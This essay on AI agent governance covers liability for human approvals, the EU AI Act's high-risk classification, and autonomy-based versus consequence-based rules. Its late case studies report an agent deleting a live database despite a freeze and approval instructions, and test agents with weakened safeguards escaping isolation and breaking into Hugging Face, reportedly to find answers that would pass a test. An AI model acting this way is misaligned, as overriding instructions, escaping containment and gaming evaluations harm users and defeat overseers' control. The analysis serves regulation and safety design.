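The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little real control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

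A later case closely resembles supervising an AI agent. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture as well as her inattention. She was careless, but people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and that was her job.

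Approving an agent's actions is a similar job. When the agent deletes old accounts, a tested snapshot prevents more harm than the shop owner's review does. But if the vendor's contract makes the shop fully liable for everything she approves, the vendor loses its financial reason to build the snapshot into the product. Making an employee personally liable would be even worse. At a 60% catch rate, the employee would take on $80 of expected loss with each approval, so she would sensibly refuse every deletion.

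Yet approval should sometimes affect who is liable. Approvers who are never held responsible have less reason to check for mistakes, some of which are obvious. An owner who approves "Delete 640 accounts, 210 of which placed an order this month" has been careless in a way that one who approves "Clean up inactive accounts" has not. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss would make legal duties follow the decision to delegate authority to the agent. They regard oversight as meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. An approval that fails this test should not change who is liable.

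Payment law already treats approval much like this. PSD2 requires the provider to show the customer the amount and recipient. A record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment or was grossly negligent, and the provider needs further evidence. A similar rule for agents would require a vendor that relies on a user's approval to produce the request as the user saw it, and to show that an attentive person could have recognised the harm from that request.

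The vendor could test this by showing the same request to a sample of ordinary users. In Anthropic's study, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If most people would have approved a request, it is hard to call one person's approval unreasonable. Hand would have resisted part of this argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios even though most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be careless. But the owners could have bought radios, whereas a tired reviewer can't simply become more attentive. The comparison applies better to the vendors and employers who decide how many requests she gets and what each one contains.

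None of this should delay payment to an injured customer. The shop can compensate her first and then dispute the approval with the vendor, as a British motor insurer does with a car's manufacturer. The shop will need good records for that dispute. *Law at the Speed of AI* values records of who set an agent's scope and who approved each escalated action. But if the records of an approval show only who gave it, that person will be the easiest to blame. The shop should also save the screen the approver saw, the number of requests the approver had already answered that day, and the name of whoever set the approver's workload.

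## How the EU AI Act's use-based tiers treat agents

The EU AI Act places duties on companies before they sell or use an AI system, whereas liability rules decide who pays after an agent has done harm. The duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's guidance page for companies, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, explains that the Act's general definitions of AI systems and models already cover agents, so an agent is classified like any other AI system.

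The Act regulates the shop's agent lightly. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, but answering their mail isn't a high-risk use. The agent would face stricter rules if the owner let it examine customers' finances and decide who may pay for a lamp in instalments, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Those rules would apply even though the agent could do no more damage to the database than before.

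### How a system becomes high-risk

Classification starts from a system's *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text as amended in July 2026.

The provider first checks Article 5, which bans some practices outright, including social scoring and exploiting a person's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Commission considers the bans on manipulation and exploitation particularly relevant to agents. A sales agent that pressed confused elderly customers into ruinous loans would be illegal even if a person supervised it closely.

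If no ban applies, the provider checks whether the system is part of a regulated product. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. Software that stops a lift from moving with its doors open would be a safety component. Software that only predicts where the lift should wait would not normally be one, because the 2026 amendments exclude systems used solely for convenience or efficiency. Such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

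Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Being used in one of these areas isn't enough to make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of specific uses as exhaustive, so a system that orders a school's stationery isn't high-risk even though it is used in education.

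Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. The draft guidelines give examples of these conditions.

| Condition | Could qualify | Wouldn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
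| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the case |

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. *Profiling* means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

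### Where consequence and autonomy enter

Article 6(3) depends on the risk of harm, which the Act defines as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. This is close to the $pL$ of the earlier formulas, but the provider doesn't have to estimate either quantity. The European Commission treats the four conditions as the whole test and requires no separate assessment of how much harm a system could do. The conditions mainly concern how much the system influences a decision, so they reflect consequences only indirectly.

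A provider can't obtain the exemption through human approval of the output alone. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the list. It matters only as evidence of what the system does, for example that it just refines a decision someone has already made. This avoids the circular reasoning discussed earlier, in which human review lowers the rating that made the review necessary.

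Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk tier either. Suppose one agent extracts applicants' work histories, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections. The extraction might qualify as a narrow procedural task on its own, but the draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

One passage of the draft goes further and, read literally, denies the exemption to any system that is part of a complex interconnected system such as an agentic one. A program that removes duplicate CVs could then lose its exemption just because it runs alongside agents that book meeting rooms. Elsewhere the draft keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are separable and don't feed into decisions about individuals. That narrower reading makes more sense, and the final guidelines should adopt it explicitly.

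Consequences matter more directly when the Commission revises the list. Article 7 lets it add a use within the eight areas if that use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. The Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how easily someone could reverse the outcome, how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. It must also consider whether the people affected can realistically opt out and whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer. The schemes for rating individual actions mostly leave out those last two factors.

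Article 7 also rules out treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. An employer can reopen a rejected application with one click, but by then the applicant may have taken a worse job. She may also never learn that she has anything to contest.

The Commission applies these criteria to whole uses rather than single actions, and it can't use them to add uses outside the eight areas. Even if agents regularly deleted shops' databases, the Commission couldn't add the administration of ordinary business databases without new legislation, because none of the areas covers it. The Commission has to report by August 2028 on whether the Act needs new areas.

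Autonomy also matters in the Act's rules for the general-purpose models on which most agents run. The makers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in giving it that status. Unlike the use-based tiers, these duties apply whether customers use the model to hire people or to sell lamps.

### What high-risk status requires

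The Act lets providers sell high-risk systems, but Article 14 requires them to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

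Halting an agent partway through a task may not be enough to reach a safe state. If a recruiter stops an agent that has sent 90 of 200 rejection emails, the software should also hold any unsent messages and show which applicants have already received one.

Article 14 doesn't generally require human approval before an agent acts. It allows a hiring agent to reject applicants while a trained person watches and can intervene, although Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle those applicants to human review. But the duty to match oversight to risk gives a provider good reason to require approval where a mistake would matter most. For example, the agent could book interviews on its own but need a recruiter's approval before sending a rejection.

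Article 14 prescribes only one approval step, for *remote biometric identification*, such as finding someone in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks make sense because, as with bank transfers, a second person adds much less after seeing the first one's decision.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities. Judged by consequences, this exception is odd. These authorities can detain or deport people, so a second check matters more there than in a shop that uses face recognition to greet regular customers.

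Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

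Articles 14 and 26 together address most of the conditions for a useful review. Overseers should understand what they see and have the authority to refuse. The articles cover time for review only if "support" includes it, and neither limits how many requests a reviewer handles or requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. The provider must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but a recruiter who knows about the bias can still accept a plausible ranking without checking it.

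Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and normally for at least six months. The shop's 30-day retention period for low-tier records would therefore be too short for a high-risk system, even though the recorded actions are trivial.

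The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out what to record. The fields in the shop's record of its deletion, from the instruction to the approver, would be a good start.

### When the duties apply

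None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, postponed them shortly before the first were due. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Original date, if postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | |
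| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | |
| Transparency when people deal with AI | 2 August 2026 | |
| New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

A system already on the market when its high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company starts selling a recruiting agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the agent could stay outside the rules for years. This will probably be rare, since providers keep giving agents new models and tools. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

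The delay also gives the authorities time to explain what the duties mean in practice. Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, technical documents that companies may follow to be presumed compliant. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight had not reached that stage. The standards bodies had shortened the procedure for six of the most delayed drafts and were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

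The European Commission's guidelines on classification are late too. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish its draft until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the final version was planned for the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

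### Three agents through the test

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and drafts rejections. Annex III lists systems intended to analyse and filter applications and to evaluate candidates, so the agent is high-risk. The exemption doesn't apply, because ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling. Nannini and colleagues, who match common kinds of agent with the EU rules that apply to them, also classify recruitment agents as high-risk.

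The agent is high-risk because of its intended purpose. It remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves every rejection, and even if it can't send email or change any record. If it only sorted applications by the vacancy named in each, without evaluating the applicants, the provider could probably claim the exemption.

Annex III doesn't mention software development. Consider a coding agent that edits programs, runs commands and deploys changes to a retailer's live systems. Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties for such agents and, if the code goes into digital products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but they don't class them as high-risk. The agent could delete the retailer's live database without Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26 applying. Data protection law still requires the retailer to keep personal data secure, and the retailer may want approval steps and logs, but the AI Act's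 high-risk rules wouldn't require them.

The answer is less certain if the provider sells the same agent to water companies. Annex III covers safety components in the water supply, and a component can qualify if its failure endangers people or property. A provider that advertises the agent for writing test scripts could reasonably argue that it isn't a component of the water supply, but that defence is much weaker if the provider advertises it for adjusting the pumps' control software.

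A general-purpose assistant that can screen CVs and change live systems is the hardest of the three to classify. The European Commission would look at everything the provider has published about it, including the terms of service and advertisements. If this material presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

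| What the provider tells customers | What the customer does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It handles any office task | Uses it for any purpose | High-risk, and the provider has the duties |
| The terms exclude hiring, but an advertisement shows it ranking CVs | Uses it for any purpose | High-risk, because the exclusion isn't genuine |
| All the material clearly excludes hiring and other high-risk uses | Drafts letters with it | Not high-risk |
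| All the material clearly excludes hiring and other high-risk uses | Sets it up as the company's CV screener | High-risk, and the customer takes over the provider's duties |

Two assistants with the same model, tools and permissions can thus end up in different classes because only one provider consistently excludes hiring in its promotional material. The distinction has some practical basis, since a consistent exclusion will keep many customers from using the assistant to hire people, but it has no effect on what the assistant can do to a database.

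The last row follows from Article 25, which treats a company as the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A small firm could become responsible for technical documentation and a conformity assessment without being able to inspect the model. The original provider wouldn't have to hand over its documents if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

It is unclear how much a customer has to do before this happens. Building a permanent CV screener on top of the assistant surely changes its purpose, but a manager who once pastes in 60 CVs and asks for the best ten may only be misusing it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may matter more to many businesses than its guidelines on classification.

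If a general-purpose assistant is classified as high-risk, the duties cover the whole system, so the provider has to arrange logging and oversight for a product used mostly to draft letters. Because Article 14 ties oversight to risk and context, the provider can still concentrate human attention on rankings and rejections. It could also require approval before database deletions, although these did not affect the classification.

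### Whether the Act is ready for agents

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, studied these problems in a 2025 report. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presents the findings and describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added software that lets it act in the world. The Act therefore imposes duties on both the maker of the model and the provider of the finished agent, with further duties for deployers. The Future Society matched possible safeguards to the Act's articles to show who could be responsible for each.

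According to its report, as quoted by Nannini and colleagues, the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". This matters because most companies will probably follow the standards rather than work out for themselves what "commensurate" oversight means. If the standard on oversight assumes a system that gives one recommendation at a time, a provider could meet it and still have no good way to supervise an agent that takes 40 steps between recommendations.

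Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the existing rules fit. They argue that lawmakers deliberately left agents undefined so that the Act wouldn't need rewriting each time the technology changed, and that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system. Yet they agree that the draft standards only partly cover the difficulties of agents, and conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. For example, a recruiting agent might remember each recruiter's corrections and, after six months, favour graduates of two universities. If the provider can't reconstruct how this happened, it can't show that the agent is still the one it assessed.

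The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a provider can do in the meantime. Most of the draft standards were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they inferred from the Act what the standards would have to contain. Outsiders can't yet check whether that inference or The Future Society's forecast is more accurate.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers first make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Part of the inventory for the shop's agent might look like this:

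| Action | Data and systems | People affected | Rules to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about delivery | Mailbox, order history | The customer | AI Act transparency, GDPR |
| Refund a purchase | Payment system, order history | The customer | GDPR, payment law |
| Decide who may pay in instalments | Financial data, payment system | The applicant | AI Act high-risk rules, GDPR |
| Delete unused accounts | Customer database | Every customer on the list | GDPR |

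The inventory quickly shows the owner that the instalment decision changes the agent's class, which she might otherwise discover only after connecting the tool. It also collects most of the information she needs to rate consequences, even though that information isn't needed for the Act's classification. The table lists no high-risk duty for the deletion, the most dangerous action in the inventory.

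An exhaustive list is realistic for an agent with four tools but not for one with a web browser or a command line. In the second case, the provider would do better to list the agent's permissions and then reduce them. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits outside the model, so the inventory stays accurate even if someone tricks the agent.

Listing one agent's actions also won't reveal harm that arises from interactions between agents. Suppose one agent at the shop sends a replacement lamp whenever a complaint has gone unresolved for a day, while another saves up refunds and issues them every second night. Both work as designed, but some customers receive a lamp and their money back. Gardhouse and Oueslati, two researchers at The Future Society, point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges such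 risks but doesn't explain how to reduce them. The code also leaves open whether a model's maker is responsible for them. The shop can test its two agents together, but nobody can test in advance every pair of agents that might interact online.

### Why use is still worth regulating

A provider can usually determine a system's use-based class before release, which is an advantage because a high-risk system must meet the requirements when it goes on the market. A recruiting agent's purpose doesn't change from hour to hour, and its class is the same in every EU country. By contrast, cancelling an order may be harmless before the parcel ships but costly afterwards, so nobody could certify that action in advance. The advantage of use-based classes shrinks as providers sell more general-purpose assistants.

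Use-based rules can also protect people from harm that isn't visible in any single action. Suppose a recruiting agent invites 30% of male applicants and 24% of equally qualified female applicants to interviews. If 4,000 women apply, 240 of them miss an interview they should have had. Each rejection changes one database field and comes with a plausible reason, such as a gap in employment, so a reviewer could read every rejection carefully and find no reason to overturn any of them.

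The unfairness is visible only in the totals. By a standard statistical calculation, an employer would need about 850 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. Because hiring is a listed use, the provider's duties apply whether or not anyone notices the gap. Article 10 requires the provider, before anyone applies, to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them.

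Later checks depend on how long an employer keeps its records. An employer with 500 male and 500 female applicants a year would need about 20 months to reach 850 of each, more than three times the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The Act also requires the employer to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so it should probably keep at least the outcomes by sex for the full 20 months, even if it deletes the applications much sooner.

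## Consequence-based and autonomy-based rules tested on the same cases

The AI Act's tiers depend on what a system is for, so they cover bias in hiring but not the deletion of a shop's database. A consequence-based rule covers the deletion if someone rates its consequences correctly beforehand. People who prefer autonomy-based rules doubt that anyone can do this for an agent that plans its own work.

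Their doubt is reasonable, because an agent that picks one of ten tools at each of six steps has a million possible sequences of actions, too many to rate before release. Its designers can, however, decide before release how often it must involve a person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build on this point by describing one agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI at five levels of autonomy, using the same model and tools at each. At the lowest level it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at the highest it delivers a finished report.

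### The case for regulating autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy on a scale that they adapted from one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does alone | What remains for the person it acts for |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1, restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged and ready to take over |
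| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing |

They want oversight to increase with an agent's level of autonomy. An agent at A.1 may need only periodic review because its actions are predictable. One at A.4, where they place Waymo's self-driving cars, may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

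Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far the designer lets an agent operate without its user, and they name each of their five levels after the user's role. The shop's agent could clear out old accounts at any of these levels.

| Level | User's role | How the clear-out might go |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The owner looks for unused accounts and has the agent write the search |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit the plan or take over |
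| L3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks her which customers matter |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only if it gets stuck or needs her to sign off the deletion |
| L5 | Observer | The agent deletes the accounts, and she can only read the log or switch it off |

(An older scale that Lassiter and Bent include in their review names the AI's role instead of the user's. It has "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3, so a contract that mentions a level should also name the scale.)

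To make the levels enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and an independent body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later added a tool that can change a database, the certificate would lapse until the body reviewed the agent again. With a certificate, the shop's owner would have independent evidence for the vendor's claim that the agent always asks before deleting anything.

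Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and oppose building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. If developers write all the code an agent can use, they can restrict its actions, for example by blocking it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes new code can cause security breaches that its developers never foresaw, and steps that seem safe individually can combine to do harm.

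Mitchell and colleagues examine how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They conclude that risk rises with autonomy for nine and that the effects on the other five are mixed. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer agents that people keep some control over. Their evidence comes from earlier research, product descriptions and news reports, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but can't show how fast.

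The argument that designers can choose autonomy in advance applies equally to permissions. If the shop's agent has no credentials for deleting accounts, none of its million sequences will delete them. Feng and colleagues themselves treat an agent's tools and its autonomy as things designers can set separately. The case for autonomy-based rules is stronger where an agent can run code or browse the web, because the designer then can't tell much about what it can do from its list of tools, but still knows how often it will involve a person.

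The designer still has to judge consequences. An L4 agent must ask before taking consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to identify those actions reliably. Anyone building or certifying an L4 agent therefore needs some of the consequence ratings that an autonomy-based rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How an approval step lowers the level that required it

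Feng's levels are subject to the same circular reasoning that could distort a risk rating under IMDA's framework. If a law required every L5 agent to have an approval step, a vendor that added one would move its agent to L4, and the law would no longer require the step.

A regulator can break this loop by banning L5 for a given kind of agent, since a cap stays in force after the vendor complies. The certificates of Feng and colleagues are such caps. But a regulator can't work out where to set the cap from an agent's autonomy. An L5 agent that tidies the owner's photographs may be fine, while one with access to the customer database is not, and the difference lies in what each can do. In Feng's procedure, the independent body checks whether an agent stays at its level but doesn't have to decide whether that level is safe for the job.

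The circularity is more harmful when other duties depend on the level. Suppose L5 agents must save a tested snapshot before any deletion and L4 agents need not. One vendor adds the snapshot, which reduces the expected loss on the shop's live deletion from $200 to about $21. Another adds an approval request instead, which moves its agent to L4. If the owner catches only 14% of errors, as in the weakest of the earlier experiments, the expected loss with the second agent is $172, so the law would put the more dangerous agent in the class it treats as safer.

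### Looking for a measure that doesn't count approval

Feng and colleagues suggest testing autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If the agent succeeds often enough, it counts as L5. If not, the evaluator adds more kinds of help, round by round, until the agent succeeds often enough.

This comes closer to measuring how much help an agent needs than how much its designer makes it ask for. The two can differ a lot, because a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. If the evaluator leaves that requirement on and nobody answers, the agent will stall and get a low level, even though it may finish everything and get L5 with the requirement off.

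The result also depends on the pass mark. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks alone is at L5 with a pass mark of 60%, but at a lower level with one of 90%. A stricter test would thus make the agent look less autonomous, and a law with lighter duties at lower levels would regulate it less strictly.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent by inspecting its code without running it, which is cheaper and avoids the risk that the agent does harm during a test. The resulting measure still depends on oversight. The method scores two attributes of impact, the actions available to the agent and the environment it works in, and three of oversight: how the program directs the agents' interactions, whether they consult a person, and whether people can see what they are doing. A developer can add an approval step by changing one setting in the code, which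 lowers the autonomy score for the attribute that covers consulting a person.

An agent's oversight setting may also be a poor guide to how much human oversight it gets. Cihon and colleagues studied applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. A developer can set an AutoGen agent to consult a person always, only about ending the task, or never. An agent set to "always" may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An agent that consults the user can also direct other agents that never do.

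But because the five scores are separate, a regulator could ignore the score for human involvement and use the other four. Three researchers scored ten applications, five of which could run arbitrary code in an unconstrained environment and never consulted a person. A sixth, GPT-Academic, always consulted a person but had the same top scores for actions and environment. If a tired user approved everything, GPT-Academic could do as much damage as those five.

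The scores for actions and environment are close to what a consequence-based rule needs, and they don't change when somebody adds an approval step. But the researchers found actions the hardest attribute to score. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.65 on human involvement, 0.60 on environment and only 0.30 on actions. One reason is that developers can add their own tools, which a reviewer may overlook. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval, and so on the consequences of those actions.

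The table of levels in Mitchell and colleagues largely avoids the circularity because it ranks agents by what the model controls in the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between fixed paths, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. Adding an approval step wouldn't by itself change an agent's level. But the top level includes an agent that writes a ten-line script to draw a chart, unless the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" excludes it. Such an exclusion may explain why Lassiter and Bent report that no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet, even though coding agents write and run new code every day.

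IMDA's narrower test, whether an agent chooses its own steps or follows a fixed procedure, also leaves out approval. It helps estimate how likely a mistake is, but not how bad it would be. An autonomy measure that avoids the circularity therefore either estimates how likely mistakes are or, like Cihon's scores for actions and environment, begins to measure consequences.

### Five cases under three rules

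For a fair comparison, each rule should be applied using only facts that a careful person could have established before the agent started work. The use-based rule is the AI Act's high-risk tier, treated as if its duties already applied everywhere. The autonomy-based rule follows Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. It requires periodic review at the lower levels and continuous monitoring with an override at A.4, and it allows almost no agents at A.5. The consequence-based rule requires approval or a fixed limit, enforced outside the agent, for any single action that could do large or lasting harm.

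In one case, a recruiting agent ranks CVs, and a recruiter approves each rejection. In another, a shop's agent issues thousands of $40 refunds without human approval. In a third, a hospital's agent gives drugs through a pump, and a nurse approves each dose.

The fourth case is the Replit agent's deletion of a live database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that he had ordered a freeze on all changes and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to SFist (2025), it had also been told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The approval step therefore existed only in the agent's instructions, and the agent had direct access to the live data. Replit later began automatically separating development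 databases from live ones.

The fifth case began as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the purpose and meant to keep them isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. (Mitchell and her co-authors all worked at Hugging Face when they published their warning about autonomous agents, 17 months earlier.)

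| Case | Use-based rule | Autonomy-based rule | Consequence-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting agent, supervised | Checks for bias, logs and trained overseers | More than periodic review, less than continuous monitoring | Approval of each rejection, but no check of the totals |
| Replit's coding agent | Nothing | Light review if its instructions count as approval, continuous monitoring if they don't | Enforced approval for deletions, or no permission to delete |
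| Many small refunds | Nothing | Continuous monitoring and a way to stop the agent | Nothing, because each refund is minor |
| Drug pump, closely supervised | Probably an outside assessment, logs and trained overseers | Periodic review | Approval of each dose and a maximum dose set in the pump |
| OpenAI's hacking test | Nothing | Continuous monitoring, and no full autonomy | Little if rated by the task, tested isolation and close monitoring if rated by what the agents could reach |

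The use-based rule requires nothing in three of the five cases. Software development and refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act largely excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market. The use-based rule does best on the recruiting agent, because no other rule requires anyone to look for bias across thousands of applicants.

The autonomy-based rule does surprisingly well on the refunds. It requires someone to monitor the agent because the agent works alone all day, and a person who sees the daily total could notice that the agent is refunding everyone.

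It does worst on the drug pump, which gets the lightest oversight because a nurse is already supervising it. Suppose the agent proposes 100 doses a day and one in 2,000 is dangerously wrong. Even if the nurse caught 76% of these, the best rate in the earlier experiments, a dangerous dose would reach a patient about every 83 days. A maximum dose in the pump could stop many of them, but nothing in the autonomy level suggests adding one. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would catch this with their separate rating of efficacy. They contrast a medical system that suggests diagnoses with one that administers treatment itself.)

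For the Replit agent, the result of the autonomy-based rule depends on what counts as approval. An assessor who relied on the instructions would have thought the agent was closely supervised. An independent certifier would have had a good chance of finding out that it wasn't, because it would have tested whether the agent actually stopped and waited. This is an advantage of Feng's proposal, and it doesn't require hindsight, because anyone could have run the test on a dummy database beforehand.

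The consequence-based rule gives the right answer for the Replit agent only if someone knew what the agent could delete. SaaStr says it never expected its preview and development work to share a database. A user with that expectation would have rated a deletion as harmless and let the agent proceed. Replit was better placed to know which database its agent could change, so it should have supplied the rating, or at least the facts behind it.

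### What an agent is meant to do and what it could reach

For both Replit's and OpenAI's agents, the rating depends on whether the assessor considers only the intended task or everything the agent could affect. The two ratings are the same only while a boundary prevents the agent from affecting anything outside the task.

A small doubt about that boundary can matter more than everything known about the task. Let $f$ be the chance that the database is live when the user believes it is a test copy. If a wrong deletion costs $L_t$ on a test copy and $L_r$ on the live database, the average loss from a wrong deletion is

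$$(1-f)\,L_t + f\,L_r.$$

Suppose that a wrong deletion costs $50 on a test copy and $200,000 on the live database, and that 1% of deletions are wrong. Suppose also that each question costs $1 and that the user, when asked, catches 60% of errors. When the database is known to be a test copy, asking saves an average of 30 cents per deletion, less than the question costs, so the agent should go ahead. But asking becomes worthwhile once the chance $f$ that the database is live exceeds about one in 1,700. A user who is 99% sure that the agent is working on a copy should therefore still have it ask, or spend a few minutes checking which database it uses. Checking is better because the result applies to every later deletion too.

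OpenAI's test is harder to judge fairly. The agent was solving puzzles on an isolated computer, a task that would be rated as almost harmless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls. Feng and colleagues also allow that developing L5 agents may be justified, with care, where their actions can't affect the outside world. An assessor who believed the isolation worked could have cited both papers to justify light oversight.

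However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel required more than containment for full autonomy. The system must also be robustly aligned (it dependably pursues what people intend) and significantly limited in its capabilities. A model being tested for its skill at exploiting security flaws could hardly meet the last condition. More than a year before the incident, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also noted that safety researchers worried about very capable agents escaping such confinement. So an assessor had reason to ask what the agents could reach if the isolation failed.

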